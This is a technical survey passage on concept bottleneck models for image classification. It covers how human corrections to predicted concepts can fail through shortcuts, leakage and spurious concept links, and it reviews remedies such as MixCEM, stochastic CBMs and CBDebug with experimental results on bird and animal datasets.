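A "white tail" detector that uses the color of the breast gives the right value whenever the breast and tail match, as they do in most birds. A person who checks the concept against a photograph of one of these birds will find nothing to correct and will not discover the fault.

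The detector's error appears when a bird has a white breast and a dark tail. If the label predictor f was trained on true concepts, setting "white tail" to absent fully removes the breast's influence on that value. If f was trained on the detector's outputs, it may treat "white tail" as evidence about the breast. It would then misinterpret a correction about the tail as information about the breast, which is the mismatch of meanings that Saralajew and colleagues describe.

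If a detector uses the head to predict many concepts, an unusual or hidden head can make the wing, belly and tail concepts wrong together, and a standard CBM needs a separate correction for each. Park's model updates the remaining concepts after each correction, so it could need fewer corrections. But it relies on which concepts usually occur together, so for a bird with an unusual combination, entering the correct value for the breast could make the tail prediction worse.

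### Swapping detectors between models

A different test checks whether concept values mean the same thing in different models. Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez (2026), in *Assessing Reliability of Symbol Detection in Concept Bottleneck Models*, trained several CBMs independently on the same concepts and then combined the concept detector of one with the label predictor of another. They compared the accuracy of f₁(g₁(x)) with that of f₁(g₂(x)), where g₁ and f₁ are the detector and label predictor of the first model and g₂ is the detector of the second. The swap should reduce accuracy only slightly if "red" means red in both models. If f₁ instead relies on an encoding specific to g₁, it will make errors on the values from g₂.

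On CUB, five jointly trained models with a concept-loss weight of λ = 1 had an average accuracy of 70.7% with their own detectors and 70.2% with each other's. The detectors agreed with the true concept labels 95.7% of the time.

Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez weakened the concept supervision using drawings that each show one shape, with its form, colour, size and position varying between drawings. Ten yes-or-no concepts describe each drawing, and the shape's form and colour determine which of five classes the drawing belongs to.

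| Weight λ on the concept loss | Accuracy, own detector | Accuracy, swapped detector | Agreement with true concepts | Accuracy of f on true concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 98.5% | 100% |
| 0.1 | 100% | 26.1% | 56.6% | 33.8% |
| 0.01 | 99.6% | 20.5% | 51.6% | 23.3% |

With λ = 0.01, the models still classified almost every drawing correctly, but their concepts matched the true values only about half the time, as expected from random guessing. Swapped accuracy was close to the 20% expected from guessing among five classes, but it varied widely between pairs of models, with a standard deviation of 24.5 points. Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez explain this by saying that the ten units have different meanings in each model, which occasionally match those in another model by chance.

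Correcting every concept gives f the true values, so the last column shows what a complete set of corrections would achieve. In the λ = 0.01 model, truthfully correcting all ten concepts would lower accuracy from 99.6% to 23.3%. This is a far more severe version of the failure in Koh and colleagues' knee model with λ = 0.01. The experiment did not include partial corrections.

On CUB, f was 99.5% accurate when given the true concepts, so correcting every concept would work very well there. As on TravelingBirds, much of that accuracy comes from the class-level concept labels.

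Measuring ordinary concept accuracy would also have exposed the faulty models in the table, but it requires concept labels for the test images. The swap test is more useful when those labels are unavailable, because comparing the two task accuracies requires only class labels.

Passing the swap test does not show that a detector uses the right evidence. All five CUB detectors learned from the same photographs and labels, so if each inferred tail colour from the head, they would still be interchangeable. This would explain how CUB models can pass the swap test while similar models fail the masking test, although nobody has run both tests on the same models. Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez acknowledge the general problem, giving the example that if wings always appear against a blue background, even a detector trained on concept labels may use the background.

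To discourage private codes, they also propose training one detector with five label predictors at once and hiding a random fifth of the concept values from each predictor. A code that suits only one predictor then brings little benefit. At λ = 0.1, this raised swapped accuracy from 26.1% to 48.6% and accuracy on true concepts from 33.8% to 48.2%. At λ = 0.01, it helped much less, and swapped accuracy reached only 27.1%.

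Disagreement between several detectors for the same concept can also show a person which concept to check. For a photograph of a groove-billed ani, a black bird, the five CUB detectors gave probabilities of 0.02, 0.59, 0.97, 0.03 and 0.99 for "grey legs", and the model misclassified the bird as a shiny cowbird. Across the test set, the model was more often wrong when such disagreements made its label uncertain. Detectors that share a shortcut would not disagree, so this method misses the same faults as the swap test.

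### Right answers from the wrong concepts

When concept labels are weak or missing, a model can also learn reasoning shortcuts, which are wrong concepts that still give the right final label. *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) analyses these shortcuts in neuro-symbolic models, where a neural network detects concepts and a known logical rule turns them into a label. These models are like CBMs with a hand-written f. Their training data usually includes the final labels but not the concepts.

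Marconato and colleagues define a reasoning shortcut as a concept detector that fits the training labels as well as possible but does not recover the true concepts. More training on the same data cannot remove it, because there is no error left to reduce. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2025) describes it equivalently as a remapping that changes the meaning of at least one concept without making the label predictions worse.

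A sum of two handwritten digits shows how this works. The model applies the same detector to each digit, and f adds the two results. The training set contains only two kinds of example:

- an image of 0 and an image of 1, with the label 1
- an image of 0 and an image of 2, with the label 2

The intended detector recognises the digits correctly. Another detector maps images of 0 to 1, images of 1 to 0, and images of 2 to 1. It gives 1 + 0 = 1 for examples that add 0 and 1, and 1 + 1 = 2 for examples that add 0 and 2, so it also gets every label right.

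If a, b and c are the values assigned to images of 0, 1 and 2, the labels require a + b = 1 and a + c = 2. Digits cannot be negative, so a must be 0 or 1. The intended solution is a = 0, b = 1 and c = 2, and the only other solution is a = 1, b = 0 and c = 1. Both fit the labels equally well.

The fault appears on a new combination of digits. For images of 1 and 2, the shortcut detector returns 0 and 1, so f predicts 1 instead of 3.

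Correcting only some of the concepts can make a correct prediction wrong. For images of 0 and 2, the shortcut model returns 1 and 1 and correctly predicts 2. If a person changes the first value to 0, the prediction becomes 0 + 1 = 1, which is wrong. Changing the second value to 2 restores the right answer because f adds the two values. When f is the true rule, correcting every concept always gives the right answer.

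### When f is learned as well

A standard CBM also has to learn f, which leaves more room for error. In *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens*, Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2025) define a joint reasoning shortcut as a concept detector and a label predictor that together fit the labels perfectly even though at least one of them has the wrong meaning.

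In their example, the label is 1 if the sum of two digits is odd and 0 otherwise. The training pairs are even–even, odd–odd and odd–even, but never even–odd. A model can reduce every even digit to 0 and every odd digit to 1, then subtract the second value from the first. This gives 0, 0 and 1 for the three kinds of pair, which matches the labels. For an even–odd pair it gives −1, which never occurred in training, and the prediction fails.

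Even a complete correction may not help here. If a person replaces the values 1 and 0 with the true digits 7 and 4, f receives inputs that did not occur in its training.

Bortolotti and colleagues prove that training recovers the intended concepts and label predictor under the following conditions:

1. The input determines the true concepts without ambiguity.
2. The true concepts determine the label without ambiguity.
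3. The label predictor cannot become more confident by hedging. If two sets of concept values lead to different labels, a mixture of the two must not give any label a higher probability than the better of the two gives its own.
4. No joint reasoning shortcut exists among detectors and label predictors that make definite, all-or-nothing choices.
5. The model fits the labels as well as possible.

The fourth condition matters most. Let α be a mapping from true concepts to detected ones, β a mapping from detected concepts to labels, and β* the true rule. The condition requires that no pairs (α, β) other than those with the intended meaning satisfy β(α(c)) = β*(c) for every combination c of true concepts in the training data. When combinations are missing, as with the missing even–odd digits, the equation has to hold in fewer cases, so more pairs can satisfy it.

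Bird photographs violate the first condition whenever the tail is out of view, and a concept list that fits two species equally well violates the second. The theorem is therefore more useful for explaining possible failures on CUB than for guaranteeing correct results.

Even when all the conditions hold, the model may recover the concepts in a different order or with their values swapped, with f compensating for the change. Someone still has to match each unit to its name. Otherwise, when a person sets a concept to "present", f may receive the value for "absent".

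### What concept labels and other remedies achieved

Bortolotti and colleagues first trained a CBM without concept labels to predict the sum of two digits, using data that provably allow no shortcut. Its F1 score was 0.98 for the task labels and 0.99 for the concepts. F1 combines the share of detections that are right with the share of true cases found, and a perfect score is 1. When the task was only to predict whether the sum was odd, the F1 score was 0.90 for the task labels but 0.09 for the concepts.

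They then trained on the three kinds of pair described above and tested on the missing even–odd pairs. "Concept labels" means the detector learned from the true digits, and "rule examples" means f learned from true digits with their labels.

| Extra supervision | Label score, familiar pairs | Label score, new pairs | Score of f on true digits, new pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.47 |
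| Rule examples | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.58 |
| Concept labels | 0.97 | 0.40 | 0.31 |
| Both | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.69 |

Concept labels alone were not enough, because they fix the meaning of the digits but not f's output for an even digit followed by an odd one. Only the model with both kinds of supervision did well on the new pairs.

The last column approximates what complete corrections would achieve, though Bortolotti and colleagues computed it to evaluate f, not corrections. The model trained with concept labels alone scored 0.31 with true digits, no better than the 0.40 it scored with its own predictions. Even the model with both kinds of supervision scored lower with true digits than with its own predictions, although its true-digit score of 0.69 varied greatly between runs. An accurate concept detector therefore does not guarantee that the label predictor will work properly when concepts are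 corrected.

Remedies without extra labels mostly failed when f was learned. Bortolotti and colleagues tried making the model reconstruct the input image from its concepts and encouraging it to use all concept values equally often, but neither improved the concepts. Training the model to give similar outputs for altered versions of the same image stopped it from merging different digits into one concept, but did not give the concepts their intended meaning.

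When f is a known rule, more can be done to prevent shortcuts. Marconato and colleagues trained models to add two digits using every possible pair, and between 83% and 100% of the well-fitted models still learned a shortcut, depending on the method. When they forced each model to process the two digits separately, none did. But separate processing was not enough when the training data left out many pairs, as in the example with 0, 1 and 2.

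Adding a second task can resolve that example. If the model must also predict the product, the correct label for images of 0 and 2 is 0, but the shortcut detector gives 1 × 1 = 1, so it is ruled out. In an experiment of this kind with three pairs of digits, one method's concept F1 score was 0% when it learned only addition, 38% when it learned only multiplication and 99.8% when it learned both.

A few concept labels can have the same effect. *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (2026) uses one labelled image of each digit to choose between meanings that fit the task labels equally well. In the sum example, one labelled image of 0 would be enough if the detector treats all images of 0 alike, because a = 0 forces b = 1 and c = 2.

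Marconato and colleagues also tested a more realistic task, which used dashboard-camera scenes, 21 concepts such as "red light" and "pedestrian", and a fixed set of traffic rules. A model that confuses pedestrians with red lights still stops correctly for both, but it would be dangerous if someone reused its concepts in an ambulance that may ignore red lights. Concept labels raised the average concept F1 score from 39.4% to 60.5% but lowered the score for the final label from 71.4% to 68.2%. They did not fix the concepts for turning left, because annotators had marked many of those concepts as absent in scenes where they were needed to explain the turn.

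## Correcting concepts on inputs unlike the training data

An X-ray from a worn-out machine may be grainy but still readable. A CBM trained on clean X-rays will get many concepts wrong on such an image, and a radiologist can correct them. But in several popular kinds of CBM, corrections help much less on these images than on clean ones. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, who developed MixCEM, traced the problem to image information that remains in the model even after a person has corrected every concept.

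### What a concept embedding model keeps after a correction

A standard CBM gives the label predictor f one number per concept, so it loses accuracy when the concept list is too short to determine the label. A concept embedding model (CEM) gives f a vector for each concept instead, with 16 numbers in most of these experiments. From the image x, the model computes one vector for "present", c⁺(x), and one for "absent", c⁻(x). It also estimates the probability p̂ that the concept is present, and passes f the mixture

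ĉ = p̂·c⁺(x) + (1 − p̂)·c⁻(x)

A person who marks the concept as present sets p̂ to 1, so f receives c⁺(x). The model still computes c⁺(x) from the image, and the vector can contain any information that helped predict the label in training.

Suppose each vector has two numbers, and the model has learned c⁺(x) = (1, w) and c⁻(x) = (0, w) for "webbed feet", where w is 1 if the image contains water and 0 otherwise. Suppose also that the label predictor f uses the formula from the waterbird example, −3 + 2·(first number) + 4·(second number). If a person sets "webbed feet" to absent for a landbird over water, f receives (0, 1), and the probability of "waterbird" is still 0.73. The second number is a side channel that carries information about the water, and it stays the same whether the person sets the concept to present or absent.

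When a person corrects every concept in a standard CBM, by contrast, f receives only the values that person supplied, so its accuracy must be the same on clean and degraded versions of the same test images.

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues call the other models' failure "leakage poisoning". The extra information is useful on familiar images, but on unfamiliar ones it can take values that f never received in training, which distort the prediction. The researchers plotted a CEM's vectors for clean and noisy bird photographs in two dimensions, and the two sets formed separate clusters that remained separate after full correction.

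### A minimum standard for corrections

They also propose a standard that corrections should meet, called bounded intervenability. After a person corrects some of the concepts, the model should be at least as accurate as the best possible guess from the corrected values alone. In symbols,

E_test[ P_model(y | x, c_S) ] ≥ E_real[ P(y | c_S) ]

Here S is the set of corrected concepts and c_S their true values. The left side is the average probability that the corrected model gives to the true label y on the test images. The right side is the average probability that someone who knows c_S but has not seen the image would give to the true label. The inequality should hold for every set S and every test distribution.

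For example, suppose 10 of 200 equally common bird species have webbed feet. Someone who knows only whether a bird has webbed feet will guess its species correctly one time in 10 if it does and one time in 190 if it doesn't. This averages to 1% over all the birds, so a model with that one concept corrected should reach at least 1% accuracy. If the corrected concepts identify the species completely, the model should reach 100%.

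Nobody can compute the right side exactly for real data, so Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues approximate it with a small network whose only inputs are true concept values, some of which they hide at random during training. They also used this image-blind baseline on TravelingBirds.

The definition covers every test distribution, including one of only landbirds over water. The CEM in the example would fail there, because it gets every bird wrong even though "webbed feet" determines the label. But an experiment can only check the distributions someone thought to test, so a model can pass on noisy photographs and still fail on these birds.

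### MixCEM's fixed vectors and its gate

MixCEM splits each concept vector into a part that is the same for every image and a part that depends on the image:

c⁺(x) = c̄⁺ + (1 − H(p̂))·r⁺(x)

The global vector c̄⁺ is fixed after training, and the residual r⁺(x) is computed from the image. The vector for "absent" has the same form. H(p̂) is the entropy of the concept prediction, −p̂·log₂ p̂ − (1 − p̂)·log₂(1 − p̂). It is 1 when p̂ is 0.5 and falls to 0 as p̂ approaches 0 or 1.

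The factor 1 − H(p̂) shrinks the residual when the concept prediction is uncertain. It is 0 at p̂ = 0.5, 0.53 at 0.9 and 0.92 at 0.99. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues chose it because a CEM's concept predictions were much less certain on noisy photographs than on clean ones. The factor should therefore shrink the residuals on a badly degraded image, so that a correction inserts something close to a constant, as in a standard CBM. Most of the extra information stays available on a familiar image.

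The gate relies on probabilities that reflect how often the detector is right, but neural networks are often overconfident. After training, the method therefore rescales each concept's logit z to a·z + b, with a and b fitted on validation images.

Training minimises the usual label and concept losses plus a third term, the label error when f receives only the global vectors, mixed according to the true concepts. This term trains the global vectors to carry as much information about the label as possible. Training also drops residuals at random so that f learns to predict the label without them.

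The third term matters because fixed vectors can be useless. A probabilistic CBM (ProbCBM) also inserts a fixed vector when a person corrects a concept, but it learns that vector only by detecting the concept. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) describes a benchmark in which the label depends on three concepts, two of them so hard to see that the detector does no better than chance. For those two, ProbCBM's vectors for "present" and "absent" end up nearly identical, so correcting either concept barely changes the prediction.

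In one ablation, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues removed the concept loss from MixCEM. Corrections still raised its accuracy considerably, because the third term had trained f on true concepts. A model can therefore respond well to corrections even if it was never trained to predict the concepts correctly.

### Accuracy on noisy images

The main test added random noise to each image, setting up to 10% of its colour values to their minimum or maximum. It used stored concept labels instead of corrections from a person. The table shows task accuracy on CUB with 22 of the 112 concepts, before correction and after correcting all 22. Hybrid CBMs have extra unnamed units, and IntCEM is a CEM trained with simulated corrections.

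| Model | Clean, before | Clean, after | Noisy, before | Noisy, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard CBM | 56.5% | 79.6% | 5.4% | 79.6% |
| ProbCBM | 60.6% | 87.8% | 4.3% | 87.8% |
| Hybrid CBM | 72.1% | 87.5% | 4.8% | 24.3% |
| CEM | 74.4% | 92.1% | 6.8% | 44.6% |
| IntCEM | 72.6% | 96.1% | 8.0% | 78.0% |
| MixCEM | 74.6% | 96.6% | 11.6% | 90.4% |
| True concepts, no image | – | 87.6% | – | 87.6% |

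The noise made every model nearly useless without corrections. Full correction brought the standard CBM and ProbCBM to the same accuracy as on clean photographs, but the CEM reached less than half of its clean accuracy. With 60% of the concept groups corrected, the CEM was right on 29.7% of noisy photographs, compared with 55.5% for the baseline that ignored the image, so using the image made the CEM less accurate.

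MixCEM was the only model in the table that clearly beat the image-blind baseline on noisy photographs after full correction, so some of the information it took from the image was still useful. It remained less accurate than on clean photographs.

The standard CBM is equally accurate on clean and noisy images, but its 79.6% is eight points below what the same 22 true values allow, so it fails the proposed standard on both. Joint training had let its f rely on leakage in the predicted values, and corrections overwrite those values.

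Results are similar on three other datasets. Animals with Attributes 2 (AwA2) has photographs of 50 species with 85 class-level concepts. The second dataset is a version of AwA2 with only nine of those concepts. The third, CIFAR-10, has small pictures of ten kinds of object, with 143 machine-labelled concepts. All figures are for noisy images after full correction.

| Dataset | Standard CBM | CEM | IntCEM | MixCEM | True concepts, no image |
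|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB, 112 concepts | 98.0% | 96.1% | 99.7% | 99.9% | 100% |
| AwA2, 85 concepts | 99.5% | 44.8% | 64.7% | 100% | 100% |
| AwA2, 9 concepts | 69.6% | 35.5% | 42.1% | 83.7% | 76.4% |
| CIFAR-10, 143 concepts | 89.3% | 75.3% | 82.9% | 88.9% | 91.3% |

In the second row, the CEM received the true values of all 85 concepts, which together identify the animal with certainty, yet it misclassified more than half of the noisy photographs. With the same corrections, it classified 98.9% of the clean photographs correctly. Leakage poisoning can therefore occur even when the concept list is complete. On CUB with all 112 concepts, the same type of model lost less than three points, so the size of the effect varies greatly between datasets.

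The standard CBM in the third row probably has the same problem as on CUB with 22 concepts. Correcting all nine concepts on clean photographs lowered its accuracy from 76.3% to 69.6%.

### Which shifts the experiments covered

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues also tested the models on images they blurred, rotated and rescaled, or reduced to a lower resolution. With all concepts corrected, MixCEM beat the CEM and IntCEM by up to about 20 points on bird and animal photographs reduced to a quarter of their size.

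In another experiment, the models learned from images of handwritten digits and were tested on photographs of house numbers. They had to judge whether the sum of 11 digits exceeded a quarter of the maximum possible sum, with the identities of five digits as concepts. After full correction, MixCEM's score for separating the two answers was about 31 points above the CEM's and 3 points above ProbCBM's.

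Of these shifts, only the one in TravelingBirds breaks a spurious correlation. Noise, blur and a new style of digit make an image harder to read, but they had no link to the label in training that could mislead the model. MixCEM's results on TravelingBirds were mixed, as described earlier. ProbCBM was another model that beat it on the shuffled backgrounds with all 112 concepts and no corrections.

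The strong evidence for MixCEM thus comes from tests on corrupted images, but the simulated person in those tests always knew the right concept value. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues point out that when the shift makes a concept unreadable, an expert cannot correct it, and leaked information may still distort the prediction.

### A shortcut that leaves the detector certain

The gate closes when the concept detector is uncertain. Noise causes uncertainty, but a shortcut may do the opposite.

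The two-number example can be rebuilt as a MixCEM with global vectors (1, 0.5) and (0, 0.5) for "webbed feet". The residual adds 0.5 to the second number over water and subtracts 0.5 over land. With the gate fully open, this is the original CEM. Closing the gate keeps the second number at 0.5, so the background has no effect.

Now suppose the detector uses only the feet and is very accurate. For the landbird over water, it correctly returns a probability of 0.01 for "webbed feet". The gate is then 0.92, the second number is 0.96, and the probability of "waterbird" is 0.70. Confirming that the bird has no webbed feet leaves the label wrong. If the detector had returned 0.5, the gate would have closed, and the same correction would have lowered the probability of "waterbird" to 0.27. In this example, the model misclassifies the landbird whenever the detector returns a probability below about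 0.11 for "webbed feet".

The gate measures certainty about the feet but doesn't account for the water, which is the shortcut. A better feet detector therefore lets more of the shortcut through.

A detector that relies on the shortcut can make predictions that are just as confident. If it has memorised the training backgrounds in TravelingBirds, its predictions may still be confident when a bird appears against the wrong background. Rescaling the probabilities would not reveal this, because the validation photographs pair birds with backgrounds as in training, and the detector's predictions on them are correct.

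The gate should help when a shortcut and the real evidence push the detector's output in opposite directions. In the earlier example, the contaminated "webbed feet" detector output 0.73 for the landbird over water. At that value the gate is 0.16, so it would remove most of the residual.

These are inferences from the formula. The TravelingBirds results do not isolate the gate's effect, because MixCEM also differs from a CEM in its global vectors and its training. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues credit the robustness to spurious correlations to the global vectors, which are the same for every image and so force the model to represent birds on typical and untypical backgrounds in the same way. Their ablations on noisy photographs also suggest that training matters at least as much as the gate. Corrections were less effective when the third loss term had too little weight, but they still worked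 well without the rescaled probabilities.

The EYE penalty differs here because it discourages reliance on the side channel during training, regardless of how certain the detector is. In his later defence of leakage, Espinosa Zarlenga lists harm to corrections under distribution shift as one of the safety objections and does not try to rebut it.

### Spreading one correction to other concepts

Leakage poisoning concerns information that a correction fails to change. *Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes another group of models, in which correcting one concept also changes correlated concepts, so that people need to make fewer corrections.

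Vandenhirtz, Laguna and colleagues (2024), in *Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, give the example of a yellow warbler whose main colour the model has missed. A person who enters "yellow" has also made a yellow crown more likely. To use this, their model treats the concept logits as draws from a joint normal distribution with mean μ and covariance Σ, both of which a network learns. If a person's correction moves the logit of concept 1 from μ₁ to η₁, the expected logit of concept 2 becomes

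μ₂ + (Σ₂₁ / Σ₁₁)·(η₁ − μ₁)

Suppose the logits for "yellow" and "yellow crown" are both −1, which is a probability of 0.27, and the ratio Σ₂₁/Σ₁₁ is 0.8. If entering "yellow" raises its logit by 3, the logit for "yellow crown" rises by 2.4, to 1.4, and its probability rises to 0.80. Too large a change to the first logit would outweigh the information from the image, so Vandenhirtz and colleagues keep the corrected logit within a confidence region around the prediction.

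Singhi, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Intervention Efficacy via Concept Realignment in Concept Bottleneck Models*, add a small network to a trained CBM. After each correction, the network takes the current concept values and predicts better values for those the person has not corrected. They train it on simulated corrections, with the true concepts as targets.

On CUB, the model with the added network reached 93.9% accuracy, the same as with everything corrected, after about 16 corrections instead of 24. On AwA2, it reached 98% after 12 corrections instead of 19. For one photograph of a groove-billed ani, it predicted the right species by the fourth correction, while the model without the network still predicted a red-winged blackbird.

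Newer models link concepts in other ways. Park assumes that each image belongs to one of several hidden types, within which the concepts are independent. A correction changes the probability of each type, which changes the predictions for the other concepts. *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* extends this effect to unnamed residual variables, so a correction can also change part of the side channel.

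### When the link between concepts is spurious

All these models learn the links between concepts from training data, and they use a link in the same way whether or not it holds outside that data. Suppose "water" and "webbed feet" are both concepts, and the training photographs link them as strongly as "yellow" and "yellow crown". A new photograph shows a landbird in front of a lake half hidden by fog. The model gives both concepts a probability of 0.27, which is rightly low for webbed feet but too low for water, since the lake is there.

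When a person correctly changes "water" to present, the probability of "webbed feet" rises to 0.80, so a concept that was right becomes wrong. If f uses only the feet and ignores the background, as it should, it now predicts a waterbird. The same correction would have been harmless in a standard CBM with the same f. The shortcut is in the links between concepts, which the earlier division into concept detector, label predictor and side channel did not include.

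Spreading a correction to other concepts can also hide the new error it causes. Singhi and colleagues next ask the person about the concept whose updated probability is closest to 0.5. A strong spurious link could move "webbed feet" from 0.27 to 0.99, which would make it one of the last concepts the person is asked about.

A spurious link between concepts can also improve the label prediction. Suppose the model wrongly predicts webbed feet for a landbird over water, and its label predictor f relies on the background. Correcting the feet to absent also lowers the probability of "water", because the two occurred together in training. The model is now wrong about the water, but its label prediction improves. Correcting a relevant concept tends to weaken the shortcut, while correcting the shortcut concept spreads the error to relevant concepts.

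No published experiment appears to have tested this by breaking a link between concepts and then correcting one of them. Vandenhirtz and colleagues evaluated their model on synthetic tables, CUB and CIFAR-10, and Singhi and colleagues used the standard test sets of CUB, AwA2 and a collection of celebrity faces. Singhi and colleagues examined only one mismatch between training and testing, and it was mild. They trained the added network on corrections made in order of uncertainty, then made corrections in random order. The network still helped, but clearly less than one trained on random order, so it had adapted to the order of the corrections.

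De Felice and colleagues object that stochastic CBMs capture only associations and are therefore vulnerable to spurious correlations. Their experiment with coloured digits comes closest to testing this, but its results concern the final label, so they do not show what happens to neighbouring concepts.

Heidemann and colleagues' generated scenes could be used to test this directly. Someone could train one of these models on scenes where a torus and an icosphere always appear together, then correct "torus" to present in scenes that contain only a torus. If the model's "icosphere" predictions became less accurate, the correction would have spread the spurious correlation.

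In De Felice and colleagues' own model, corrections spread only along links that are meant to be causal. An algorithm proposes links from the data. If the data leave a link's direction open, a language model is queried ten times about it, and the answers are used to set the direction or remove the link as spurious. Their model predicts each concept from its causes, so correcting "smoker" updates "bronchitis". If the link between water and webbed feet is removed, correcting one doesn't change the other.

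This protection also prevents the model from using a truthful correction as evidence about causes. A doctor who learns that a patient has bronchitis has some reason to think the patient smokes, but correcting "bronchitis" in this model does not change its prediction for "smoker". The stochastic model would change that prediction, but it would do the same for a concept that was correlated with bronchitis only by coincidence in the training data.

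## Removing concepts and retraining the model

Even a correction that spreads to other concepts affects only one image. A birdwatcher who notices that a model relies on water to recognise waterbirds would rather fix this for every photograph at once. The simplest way is to delete the water concept, and a 2022 experiment suggested that deleting concepts works well. Later experiments found that deletion alone can do little or cause harm, so newer methods also retrain the model.

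### Deleting concepts in 2022

In *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou found a direction for each concept in a trained network's internal activity, using either example images or CLIP, a model that represents images and text as vectors in the same space. An image's score for a concept measures how far the network's activity for that image points in the concept's direction. The label predictor f is linear and gives most concepts a weight of zero.

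A test of concept removal used MetaShift, a dataset that groups photographs of an object by what else they show. In one scenario, every training photograph of a table also contains a dog, while the test photographs of tables contain no dogs. The model chooses among five classes and tends to learn that a dog is evidence for "table".

Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou deleted the weight that connects "dog" to "table", which they call pruning. "Dog" could still count for or against the other four classes. In a second version, they also scaled up the remaining positive weights for "table" by the factor

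1 + (sum of the deleted weights) / (sum of the remaining weights)

Suppose the weights for "table" are 3 for "dog", 2 for "wood" and 1 for "plate", a total of 6. Pruning "dog" leaves a total of 3, so the remaining weights are multiplied by 2 to restore the original total. "Wood" then has a weight of 4 and "plate" a weight of 2.

Across ten scenarios, pruning raised average accuracy from 65.6% to 68.6%, and pruning with rescaling raised it to 75.0%. Fine-tuning on images like those in the test set raised it to 85.9%, so pruning with rescaling achieved almost half of that gain without any images. Accuracy rose less in a version with a side channel, from 65.7% to 71.3%, because information about the dog could still reach the label through that channel.

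Most of the improvement came from the rescaling, and pruning alone lowered accuracy in three of the ten scenarios. This is unsurprising because a photograph without a dog should already have a low score for "dog", so deleting that weight changes little. The model's main weakness on such photographs is giving too little weight to the table itself, and rescaling increases that weight.

### Thirty people choose what to delete

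Those edits required knowing the shortcut in advance, so Yuksekgonul and colleagues asked 30 machine-learning practitioners and researchers to edit models for nine scenarios without telling them what the shortcut was. For the class with the shortcut, each person saw the ten concepts with the largest positive weights and chose which to delete.

Participants deleted 3.65 concepts per scenario on average and took 34 seconds. Accuracy on the affected class rose from 62.0% to 71.9%. Deleting the same number of concepts at random lowered it to 60.4%, so the gain came from which concepts people chose. Each of the 30 participants improved the models on average, but only eight improved every model.

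When the training photographs of keyboards all contained cats, user edits to the model with a side channel raised accuracy on keyboards from 52% to 79% and overall accuracy from 76.4% to 81.1%. If the five classes are equally large, accuracy on the other four fell by less than a percentage point on average. So in at least this scenario, the improvement on keyboards was not mainly due to the model predicting that class more often, which can by itself raise accuracy on a class.

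### A reproduction that found no benefit

In 2024, Midavaine, Cánez Ildefonso and colleagues repeated these experiments in *[Re] On the Reproducibility of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*. They confirmed that post-hoc CBMs can be nearly as accurate as the original networks, but could not reproduce the benefit of editing.

In the main test, pruning changed accuracy from 86.37% to 86.39%. In the user study, participants' deletions lowered accuracy from 82.2% to 73.3%, slightly below the 74.1% from random deletions. An algorithm that searched for the best concepts to delete reached only 74.7%, which suggests that deleting that many concepts lowers these models' accuracy whichever ones are chosen.

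The two sets of experiments may not be directly comparable. The unedited models in the reproduction were about 20 points more accurate than the original ones, so the shortcut had lowered accuracy less and an edit had less to recover. Midavaine and colleagues also had to write some of the missing code themselves. Still, their result makes it risky to rely on the gains reported in 2022.

### Why Enouen and Galhotra retrain

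Enouen and Galhotra use removal only as a first step, because other concepts may still carry the deleted information and the model may have learned too little besides that information. An earlier version of their work, *Debugging Concept Bottlenecks through Intervention*, attributes the problem to concept detectors that are incomplete or entangled.

Enouen and Galhotra's method, CBDebug, retrains the model on data in which the marked concepts no longer predict the label well. They presented it at the ICLR conference in 2026.

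They tested it mainly on Waterbirds and on a version of MetaShift that differs from the 2022 one. In this version, the model is trained on 2,738 photographs to tell cats from dogs, and the shortcut is whether the scene is indoors or outdoors.

Both datasets have two classes and two kinds of background, so worst-group accuracy here is the accuracy on the worst of four groups.

Enouen and Galhotra used a post-hoc CBM, whose concepts are described in words, and PIP-Net, which finds its own concepts as recurring image patches, such as a type of beak or a stretch of bamboo. PIP-Net's concepts have no names, so a user judges each one by looking at the ten training patches that activate it most.

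### From a marked concept to a weight for each image

A user marks the concepts that seem irrelevant to the task, such as "beach" and "forest". CBDebug removes these concepts from the model but keeps the model's scores for them on every training image. The scores serve as rough background labels, so nobody has to label thousands of photographs by hand.

CBDebug then makes a copy of the data in which it shuffles the class labels among the images. In the real data, a high score for "beach" usually goes with the label "waterbird". In the shuffled copy, the two are unrelated. A classifier learns to tell real pairs of scores and labels from shuffled ones, and its output η is the probability that a pair comes from the shuffled copy. Each image gets the weight

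u = η / (1 − η)

A pair that is rare in the real data but common in the shuffled copy gets a large weight, so its image has more influence on the retrained model.

For Waterbirds, η and the weight can be calculated exactly from the group sizes if "water" is the only marked concept and the model always detects it correctly. Of the 4,795 training images, 1,113 show waterbirds and 3,554 have a land background. Shuffling the labels would produce about 1,113 × 3,554 / 4,795 = 825 waterbirds on land, but the real data contain only 56. The best possible classifier would therefore give such a pair η = 825 / (825 + 56) = 0.94, and the weight would be 825 / 56, or 14.7.

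| Group | Real images | Expected after shuffling | Ideal weight | Average weight CBDebug gave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 2,729 | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| Landbird over water | 184 | 953 | 5.2 | 2.9 |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 825 | 14.7 | 7.1 |
| Waterbird over water | 1,057 | 288 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

The last column gives the average weights for one randomly chosen user. They are high and low for the right groups but less extreme than the ideal weights, probably because the concept scores describe the background imperfectly. With the ideal weights, land backgrounds would make up 74% of the total weight in each class. CBDebug's weights remove much of the correlation, but not all of it. With them, land backgrounds make up about 39% of the weight for waterbirds and 88% for landbirds, compared with 5% and 95% before weighting.

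### Adding backgrounds to typical images

Large weights on a few dozen images can make training unstable, so CBDebug also changes some of the images that fit the shortcut. It alters an image with probability

p = ( (u_max − u) / (u_max − u_min) )^γ

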